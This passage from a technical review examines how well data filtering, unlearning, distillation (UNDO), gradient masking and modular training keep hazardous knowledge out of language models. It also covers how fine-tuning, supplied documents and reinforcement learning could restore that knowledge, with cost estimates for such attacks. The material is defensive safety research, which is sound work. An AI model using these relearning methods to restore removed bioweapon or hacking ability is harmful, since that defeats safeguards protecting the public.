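The 126 steps are also a poor guide to how filtering compares with unlearning, because the two models had different targets to reach. The TAR model had to recover part of what it once knew, since it was built on a Llama, and O'Brien and colleagues measured 72% on the full test for a Llama of that size. The filtered model had to score higher than its unfiltered counterpart ever had. TAR lasted 66 steps at the same rate, so a direct comparison of step counts would put its relative relearning cost at about 0.5, as if it were halfway to real removal. A fairer comparison would attack the filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model and score both on cloze questions.

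### Filtering single tokens

If a news story about farming contains one sentence on *E. coli*, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep the sentence or discard the story. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the unwanted words. They tried to keep models from learning medicine while leaving their knowledge of biology intact, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

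No large collection of text with each medical token marked existed, so the researchers made one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. Another model picked out 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already marked. The second rule catches whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter". Running this process over all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they used the marked text to train a small classifier that reads the words on both sides of each token.

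They then tried two ways of filtering. *Loss masking* leaves the medical tokens in the text but never trains the model to predict them. With $m_t = 0$ for a medical token and $m_t = 1$ for any other, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The model can still read the medical tokens as context, and may learn something from them. *Removal* uses the same loss but also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it, but this leaves the text full of gaps.

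Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, while their other abilities suffered little apart from a slight loss in biology. They answered open questions with nonsense, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

To express the effect as a single number, Rathi and Radford asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to be equally bad at medicine. They trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted their prediction error on medical text against training compute, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. For a filtered model that used compute $C$ and ended with error $L$, they read from this plot the compute $C_{\text{base}}(L)$ at which an unfiltered model has the same error. The slowdown is

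$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{base}}(L)}.$$

For 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The slowdown grew with model size for every kind of filtering, because extra compute improved unfiltered models' performance on medicine faster than filtered models'.

The larger figure is rough. The models span only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so a slowdown of nearly four orders must come from extrapolating below the smallest unfiltered model. The figure also describes the filtered model before any attack. An attacker doesn't need 7,000 times as much training to restore the medical knowledge, since the filtered model has already learned grammar, biology and everything else that medical text relies on.

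The relearning test directly measured how much fine-tuning an attacker would need. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached this level in the fewest steps. They also attacked an unfiltered model that had unlearned medicine with RMU. The table gives the results for the largest models.

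| Defence | Fine-tuning needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

RMU's relative relearning cost is 1/13, or about 0.08, when the token-removal model is used as the clean model, which suggests suppression. The ratio rises to 0.67 when the document-filtered model is used instead, which suggests something much closer to removal. The document-filtered model was less suitable as a clean model because it had presumably learned some medicine from scattered sentences.

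The 1.5-fold advantage is far below the tenfold one that O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering. O'Brien's team used a broader filter, while Rathi and Radford set theirs to balance missed documents against false alarms. The target of matching the unfiltered model exactly probably mattered too, because it requires the last, slow improvements that every defended model has to make. The RMU model began with a much higher error than the filtered ones, but that error dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning started, so a less demanding target would probably have shown a bigger gap between RMU and filtering.

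The trend with size is less encouraging for open-weight developers. As models got larger, every defence took less fine-tuning to undo, as a share of pretraining compute. RMU weakened fastest, so filtering's advantage over it grew even though filtering weakened too. The largest open-weight models now have more than a thousand times as many parameters as the largest model tested.

### Supplied documents

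Filtered models can still use information given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial with the abstract at hand. The filtered models did well when they got the abstract along with the question.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this. It disrupts the processing of text on the forbidden subject, wherever the text comes from, so the models failed to find answers even when the prompt contained them. The combination was also better than filtering alone against prompts containing 16 worked examples and against distortions of the activations.

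No defence worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. This is unsurprising, because only circuit breaking had stopped the models from using the abstract in the earlier results, and fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the right paper could read it without a model's help. That limits the danger when a single abstract states the facts plainly. It is less reassuring when a capable model can explain a difficult paper or combine several, abilities that these multiple-choice questions didn't test.

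### Behaviour that needs no precise facts

Filtering also does little to prevent behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from a 2025 study by Maini and colleagues, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both for 1,218 steps on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The filtered model and its variants resisted this fine-tuning only slightly better on average, and they were much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance.

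O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge because knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. A model can learn to be rude or to agree to a request without rare documents. They caution that the models were small, and their biology experiment covers only one subject, so this distinction between knowledge and behavior is still a hypothesis.

Another worry was that a model ignorant of a subject would be harder to train to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford found this problem with document filtering, after which their model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. But after token removal, a model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in other refusals. It probably only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The filtered models were worse at distinguishing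 neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train one to answer questions about neurology but refuse those about infectious disease.

### Hacking and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than virology because so much of it is ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduces an open-weight model of roughly three trillion parameters. The Chinese company reduced the model's hacking ability before releasing the weights, amid growing fears of AI-powered attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

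Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the ability to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

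It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

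The uncut version gained about 57 points over K3, and the released version kept about 48 of them, or five sixths. Most of the improvement evidently came from training that Moonshot left in, such as general coding. The cuts also came late in training, because K3.1 Pro builds on K3 and started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. The release therefore tests filtering in the later stages of training, but it is only weak evidence of what filtering from the beginning could do.

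No relearning test of K3.1 Pro appears to be public. Moonshot planned to release the weights by November 4, 2026, so outside researchers have had little time to run one. They could measure how quickly fine-tuning raises the model's 81% score, but without the uncut version for comparison, they could not directly distinguish restored ability from new learning. An attacker may not need to fine-tune K3.1 Pro at all, since Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash already scores 85.7% on the same test.

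## Can distillation or confined training make removal last?

Distillation and confined training can both make removal last in small models, at least against attacks of a few hundred training steps. Distillation trains one model to copy another's outputs. When a model with fresh weights copies an unlearned model, it can avoid picking up the knowledge that the unlearned model suppressed. Confined training pushes what a model learns about an unwanted subject into a few chosen weights, which the developer then deletes. Both methods have produced models that relearn about as slowly as models trained on filtered data. However, neither has been tested against a large attack on a large model, and distillation showed no clear advantage in its most realistic test.

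### The same outputs from different weights

The case for distillation starts with the Korean experiment by Lee and colleagues. A bilingual model that had learned to copy an English-only model still relearned Korean quickly, while a copy that started from random weights did not. Both copies learned by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clean model's next-token probabilities,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,p_{\text{copy}}) = \sum_{v} p_{\text{clean}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{clean}}(v)}{p_{\text{copy}}(v)},$$

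where $v$ runs over every possible next token. The divergence fell towards zero for both of them.

This loss depends only on outputs, and many different sets of weights give nearly the same outputs. Training that starts from the bilingual weights only has to reach a nearby set that matches the clean model's outputs, so most of the machinery for Korean probably stays in place but no longer affects the answers. The randomly initialised copy never had that machinery, and matching the clean model's outputs did not require building any.

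The result counts against any unlearning method that trains only on outputs. These methods try to approximate a clean model's answers, usually without having such a model. Lee and colleagues used a clean model as the target, and the training still only suppressed the knowledge.

Their attacks lasted 500 steps, at ten learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, and they reported the attacker's best result at each point. The attacks had few steps but were not small relative to the models' pretraining. The language model had 100 million parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion tokens, and the attack on it used about 8 million tokens of Korean, or 0.4% as many. O'Brien's 10,000-step attack used 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. The arithmetic model had 300 million parameters and was pretrained on only about 100 million tokens, so the 2 million tokens used to attack it were 2% as many.

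### Copying an unlearned model

A developer who already has a clean model doesn't need unlearning. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the clean teacher with a model unlearned using gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens on forget text. They then trained a randomly initialized model of the same design to copy the unlearned one.

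The student was trained on the original pretraining data, which still contained Korean text. This works because the student learns from the teacher's predictions rather than from the text, and the teacher's predictions on Korean are useless after unlearning. The developer therefore doesn't have to find and remove all the Korean, and only needs labels for the forget and retain sets, which made up less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

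The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62%, compared with 80%. A student can copy whatever ability its teacher still shows, so distillation can't make up for incomplete unlearning.

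Lee and colleagues point out that developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning the large model first would add little to the cost. But the benefit depends on the small model starting from new weights. If a developer made it by trimming the large model instead, it might inherit some of the suppressed knowledge.

### UNDO: damage the weights, then repair them

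Distilling into random weights takes about as many training steps as pretraining did. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues proposed UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs), which damages the old weights instead of discarding them:

1. *Unlearn.* Run an ordinary unlearning method to get weights $\theta_u$.
2. *Add noise.* Shrink those weights and mix in random ones: $\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N$. Here $N$ is a fresh set of random starting weights, $\alpha$ sets how much damage to do, and $\beta$ scales the noise.
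3. *Distil.* Train the damaged model to copy the undamaged unlearned one. Stop when it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

Suppose one weight is 0.5 and the random value for it is 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the settings Lee and colleagues used for most of their comparisons, the new weight is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.06 \times 0.2 = 0.212$. Almost all of the change comes from shrinking the original weight. They found that $\alpha$ mattered far more than $\beta$, and that shrinking without noise could also work. Setting both to 1 replaces the original weights with random ones, as in the full distillation described above.

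They placed each result on a scale from ordinary unlearning (0) to perfect filtering (1):

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where $P$ is how well the attacked model does on the forgotten task. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the training needed for the repair, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the repair took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The strongest settings matched the filtered model with 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining. UNDO also held up better than RepNoise and sharpness-aware unlearning, both of which deteriorated a lot by the end of a 500-step attack.

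The compute saving is probably smaller than it looks, because Lee and colleagues measured it in training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher. If the teacher is the same size as the student, running it adds about two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. With equal batch sizes, 60% to 80% of retraining's steps would then take 80% to 107% of its operations. UNDO's main advantage over retraining may be that it needs few labels.

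### Why UNDO did less well on Gemma

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They used MaxEnt or RMU to unlearn hazardous biology or computer security, then applied UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise. The seven kinds of attack differed in data, passage length and learning rate. Some used a step from UNDO, perturbing the weights slightly before fine-tuning, and RepNoise resisted these attacks much less well than the others.

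UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects, whichever unlearning method was applied first, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by an average of 4.88 points. Other methods offered a similar balance between general ability and resistance to relearning, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had in the Korean and arithmetic tests.

The researchers attribute this to not training the damaged model for long enough. They had neither Gemma's original pretraining data nor the computing power to use much of it, so they distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the original 2 trillion. That forced them to do less damage. Gemma scored 55% on MMLU before UNDO and recovered to 49% at $\alpha = 0.25$, but only to 37% at 0.35. At 0.6, the value that had worked well in the small models, it stayed at 25%, the score expected from guessing.

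If Gemma needed the same share of its pretraining data as the small models did, the repair at 0.6 would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, at least 1,300 times as many as each Gemma run used. Each run took about seven hours on one H200, so at that speed the full repair would take roughly 9,300 to 16,000 GPU-hours, or $28,000 to $49,000 at $3 an hour. A company that trains such models could easily pay for that.

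The explanation is plausible, but more training might not be enough. Korean made up half of the language model's pretraining text and is easy to tell from English. Hazardous biology is a tiny part of Gemma's data and overlaps with harmless biology that the model should keep. A teacher that still answers questions about ordinary virology will pass some of that knowledge to its student, however long the distillation runs. There appears to be no public test of UNDO on a larger model or against a longer attack.

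### Choosing where a model stores what it learns

Distillation is meant to leave behind knowledge that a model has already learned. Confined training instead sets in advance where the model will store that knowledge. *Gradient Routing* describes a method called expand, route, ablate, which adds extra components to a network, directs what the network learns from forget data into them, and deletes them after training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, called selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*.

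Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and hidden units, which process each token separately. Shilov and colleagues reserved a few of these for the forget data. In their largest model, they set aside one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every layer. Training then treated three groups of text differently:

| Text | To predict the next token, the model uses | Training updates |
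|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | All weights | Only the reserved weights |
| Labelled as retain | All weights except the reserved ones | All weights except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All weights | All weights |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The rest of the model has already learned to work without them because of the rule for retain text.

For forget text, the method computes the updates to all weights as usual, then discards the updates to unreserved weights. The earlier version of gradient routing instead blocked the training signal as it passed through the network, which disturbed the updates to other weights and still let some forget data change weights that survive the deletion. In the same biology test, a model trained with the earlier version finished at about the level a weakly filtered model had reached after 20% of its training.

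### What happens to text that nobody labelled

Selective masking is meant to cope with labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as from any other. With masking, a missed document can still change any weight, but the reserved weights have already specialised in the subject, so most of the change happens there. Shilov and colleagues call this *absorption*.

They measured it by trying to remove Spanish from models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one test, they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, without a label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio of these numbers the leakage:

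$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

By the same definition, a filter's leakage is always 100%. In the largest model in this test, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled. Leakage was lower in larger models.

Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, as absorption would predict. But it changed the other weights almost as much as English did, so the size of the updates alone doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked into them. The labels were also missing at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as those with unusual vocabulary. The reserved weights may be worse at absorbing those kinds if the training data includes no labelled examples of them.

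### Seven times as many steps as RMU

The more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a model of 254 million parameters. The forget set was every article that Wikipedia's own classifier labeled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

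The first three rows of the table show how much of the full pretraining compute an ordinary, unfiltered model would need to predict each kind of text equally well. The last row shows how many fine-tuning steps brought biology back to the unfiltered model's level.

| | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 110% | 115% | 95% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 93% | 33% | 62% |
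| Biology | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Steps to relearn biology | 325 | 350 | 350 |

Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but it reduced compute efficiency on general knowledge by 5% (the paper also reports 6%). The filtered models gained on general knowledge because the freed training time went to other articles.

The attack fine-tuned every weight on an equal mixture of biology and other text. A model unlearned with RMU returned to the unfiltered model's level after 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. The masked model took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, about two thirds of the roughly 137 million biology tokens in the original training set. With the strictly filtered model as the clean model, the relative relearning cost is about 0.14 for RMU and 1 for masking.

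The masked model also had slightly worse general knowledge, which might have slowed its relearning. To check, Shilov and colleagues attacked earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose general knowledge was no better than the masked model's. The masked model still needed about as many steps to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one, but it regained biology faster at the start, which suggests that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

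All of these results measure how well a model predicts text. The models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP.

### Larger models, but a small attack

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a related method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), scaled to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, the virology modules are always updated, and the rest of the network is updated only some of the time. Deleting or switching off those modules removes the model's knowledge of virology, so one training run can produce a version with that knowledge for a vetted laboratory and a version without it for everyone else.

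They measured performance by the compute ratio, the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to predict the same text equally well. In tests on children's stories with one topic or another removed, a short attack raised GRAM's average ratio on the removed topics from 0.77 to 0.86. The ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.87 for a filtered model, and from 0.84 to 0.98, almost a full recovery, for a model unlearned with MaxEnt. The pattern was the same in an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

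A simpler approach, training on filtered data and then adding each subject back as a separate LoRA adapter that the developer can leave out, did about as well as GRAM. GRAM had a clear advantage when half the training data had no labels. Before any attack, its ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters.

Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and found that larger ones recovered less under attack. But the attacker always had the same 512 passages per subject, about half a million tokens. That equaled about 22% of the virology text in the smallest model's full training set and 0.2% of that in the largest model's, so the trend doesn't show that larger models would resist an attack that grew with them. Rathi and Radford measured relearning as a share of pretraining compute and found the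 opposite trend. Roland and colleagues expect that a better-supplied attacker would partly restore even a filtered model.

They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would preserve the separation between modules. Roland and colleagues note that Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the project, has not applied the method to its production models. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, which isolates many individual facts rather than a few broad subjects. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses a removable adapter to capture unwanted behaviors that a model learns during reinforcement learning, which is a different problem from preventing an attacker from restoring knowledge.

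### What the defender and the attacker pay

In the Wikipedia test, an attack step covered about as much text as a pretraining step, so the developer's and attacker's training can be compared in steps. Pretraining took 9,689 steps. Relearning biology took 0.5% as many after RMU and 3.6% as many after masking. The developer lost the equivalent of 5% or 6% of a training run by masking, and the attacker needed about 3% of a run more than after RMU.

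Pretraining one of O'Brien's models would cost $47,000, so those shares would cost the developer about $2,400 to $2,800. The attacker would pay $1,700 instead of $240, though the real cost might be lower given Rathi and Radford's trend with model size.

A similar calculation isn't possible for UNDO, because the attacks used to test it stopped at 0.4% of the pretraining tokens for language and 2% for arithmetic. Within those limits, its strongest versions resisted the attacks about as well as a model trained on filtered data, but producing them took most of the compute of a second training run.

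Filtering takes less compute than masking or UNDO when the labels are good. In the Wikipedia test, both filters left the model better at general knowledge than masking did, with almost the same resistance to relearning. Masking makes more sense when a developer can't label the data reliably, and UNDO makes more sense when the model has already been trained.

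## When could reinforcement learning recover removed knowledge?

Reinforcement learning (RL) should restore knowledge that an unlearned model still produces occasionally, but make no progress on facts that it never produces. In supervised fine-tuning, the attacker supplies the right answers, whereas in RL the attacker only scores answers the model writes, so training can't reinforce a correct answer until the model produces one.

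RL is an odd way to restore a list of facts, since anyone who can grade the answers usually has them already. It better suits an attacker who can't write an answer but can check one, for example by running an exploit against a target program to see whether it works.

### How GRPO learns from a model's own attempts

The most common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An attacker could use it on the model that unlearned the facts about Quillmere:

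1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, say 16, picking tokens at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A program or another language model scores each answer. The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the spread.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable.

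Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the third step as

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, called the advantage, sets how hard the update pushes on each answer.

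If eight of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9, and the others have −0.26 each. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. But if all 16 are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights.

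### How often a group is informative

If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

For groups of 16, this gives:

| Success rate $p$ | Informative groups | Answers needed per informative group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99% | 16 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 108 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.016% | 100,000 |

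Sampling larger groups doesn't reduce the number of answers the attacker needs for each success, which stays at about $1/p$. When $p$ is small, doubling the group size roughly doubles the chance that the group contains a success, but it also doubles the number of answers.

Whether that counts as stalling depends on answer length. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 questions with 20-token answers, and the model gets each right once in 100,000 tries. Getting one informative group per question would take about 2 billion tokens of output. A model of 6.9 billion parameters would need roughly $2.8 \times 10^{19}$ operations to generate them, about twice as many as O'Brien's 10,000-step attack used. This search would only be a start, since one success rarely makes an answer reliable, but a patient attacker could run it. If each answer needed 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the same search would take 500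 times as much computation. Long answers also tend to have far lower success rates, because every essential step has to be right.

### Facts that never appeared in 128 tries

A model can fail a question many times and still have the answer in its weights. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO on models that had not unlearned anything. The models answered short factual questions without looking anything up or reasoning first. The researchers removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training questions, so RL could not teach the test answers.

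Reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of real search queries from 30.2% to 46.4%. Supervised fine-tuning resulted in a score of 29.5%, even though right answers contain more information than rewards do. An evaluation that uses only supervised fine-tuning could therefore underestimate how much suppressed knowledge an attacker can recover.

Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers to each test question before RL. They then looked at the questions for which the original model's most probable answer was wrong. RL fixed about 84% of these if the right answer had appeared at least 65 times in the sample, and about 52% if it had appeared 9 to 16 times. RL fixed 6% to 13% even when the right answer had never appeared.

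This doesn't contradict the arithmetic, because no successes in 128 tries is compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%. At a rate of 1%, 15% of groups would be informative. But the test questions weren't used in training, so RL must also have improved the model's recall of facts that it never practised. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result, in which RL on rare facts enabled the model to recall common ones that it previously couldn't.

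For unlearning, an attacker may therefore not have to wait for the model to produce every suppressed fact. If one mechanism hides all 200 facts about Quillmere, rewarding the few that the model does produce could weaken that mechanism for the rest, much as supervised training on 40 of them did.

RL failed on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately obscure questions. The Llama model's score fell from 5.4% to 4.7%. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to scarce rewards. Alternatively, the models may never have learned most of these facts, which would make SimpleQA the study's closest equivalent to removed knowledge. The two explanations are hard to separate because a model that lacks a fact will rarely earn a reward for it.

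The scoring matters too. When the researchers accepted only answers that matched the reference word for word, the same Llama model reached just 32.1% on the search queries. An RL attack may therefore fail because of poor scoring.

### Why multiple-choice tests confuse the matter

A clean model that guesses on four-option questions earns a reward a quarter of the time. With groups of 16 answers, 99% of its groups contain both right and wrong answers, which gives RL a training signal even though the model knows nothing about the subject.

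Repeated scoring can then teach the model the training answers. Picking one of four options takes only two bits of information, which a few rewards can supply. For example, a model that earns nothing for B and is then rewarded for C can learn to answer C. RL on WMDP-Bio questions could in principle teach a clean model all the answers without teaching it any biology. A rising score on the training questions is therefore not evidence that the model has recovered the removed knowledge.

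Held-out questions help, but RL also rewards test-taking tricks that carry over to them, such as choosing the longest multiple-choice option. A test of RL should therefore ask for written answers, in addition to using independent held-out facts and a clean model.

A model can still guess a written answer correctly. Suppose the Quillmere mill could have burned down in any of 200 years. A clean model that guesses each year equally often is right once in 200 tries on average, and about 8% of its groups of 16 will be informative. With enough attempts, it could learn the date from rewards alone. Learning the name of the baker's dog would take much longer, because the model would have far more plausible options to choose from.

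### What a reward contains, and what a demonstration contains

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information. When one outcome is much more likely than the other, it carries less:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 0.81 bits at a success rate of 25%, 0.011 bits at 0.1%, and 0.00018 bits at 0.001%. When a model almost always fails, one more failure provides little information. A demonstration that picks out one of $N$ equally likely answers carries $\log_2 N$ bits, or about 7.6 for the year of the mill fire, however rarely the model succeeds.

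*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested this in 60 training runs in which a model had to memorise a random number between 1 and $N$. The number of attempts needed grew in proportion to $N$ with right-or-wrong rewards but stayed constant with demonstrations.

Even a long RL run supplies little information. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) describes RL on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which yields at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. A single pass through O'Brien's biology papers would supply nearly 500 times as much if each token carried one bit.

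*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why RL works so well when rewards contain so little information. This is probably because bringing out an existing ability takes very little information. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), fixing the first two tokens of a model's response brought its reasoning close to that of an RL-trained version. Choosing two tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes only about 34 bits.

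If unlearning only turns off access to knowledge that is still in the model, reinforcement learning could reverse it with very little information from the rewards. Restoring thousands of unrelated facts that are no longer in the model would require the rewards to supply at least as much information as those facts contain.

### Does RL create abilities or sharpen existing ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave the best-known argument that RL only sharpens what a model can already do. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem with success rate $p$ per attempt, the expected pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

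The RL models solved more problems when they had one attempt at each. As the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models overtook them. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before RL than after it, given 128 attempts at each.

For example, suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to zero. Average success on a single attempt rises from 26% to 47.5%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from almost 100% to 50%.

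Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the original model could solve, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, so lucky guesses don't explain its correct answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives further support. It examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after RL, and the original model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

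Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, reply that making a model more reliable at small steps can produce a new ability. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it completes all five 0.24% of the time. At 70% per step, it completes all five 17% of the time. They trained models on single steps of invented algebra, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. Of the problems that the models had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards.

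Some of these abilities were probably rare rather than absent. A model with a success rate of 0.24% would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time. Wang and colleagues call a problem beyond a model's ability if it fails all 128, whereas Yue's side would ask what happens with more attempts. Part of the dispute is therefore about how many failed attempts are enough to call a problem beyond a model's ability.

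The best evidence that RL can produce new abilities comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew exactly what the model had seen. For example, if one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The harder problems needed more of these steps than the output limit allowed. RL rewarded only a properly formatted answer that ended in the right letter.

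The model learned to merge steps and go straight from "bae" to "a". Before RL, it had solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The result also held for a 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logic circuits.

But RL needed some successes to reinforce. In the letter experiment, these came from the 60% of training problems that were short enough to solve without shortcuts. Whether the shortcuts emerged also depended on how pretraining had organised the basic rules.

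Evidence from inside the models is weaker. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in RL and active by the end, and concluded that RL had built the behaviours from scratch. But the weights may already have contained what those features were built from, just as they still contain a suppressed fact.

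### What each side predicts for unlearning

Neither side has a theory of unlearning, but each view implies predictions about it:

| State of the knowledge | If RL only sharpens | If RL can also combine |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, but sometimes surfaces | It returns | It returns |
| Suppressed, and never surfaces | It returns only if practice on related questions weakens the suppression | It may also return if its parts surface separately |
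| Removed skill whose parts remain | It stays lost | The model may rebuild it |
| Removed arbitrary fact | It stays lost, apart from lucky guesses | The same |

The views differ most over removed skills. A model that has lost a method for finding software flaws may still be able to program, read error messages and test its work. If Abdulsalam's result applies here, RL could combine these remaining skills to recover the method. A clean model with the same skills could also learn the method through RL, so recovery would count against the unlearning only if the unlearned model got the method back sooner than the clean model learned it.

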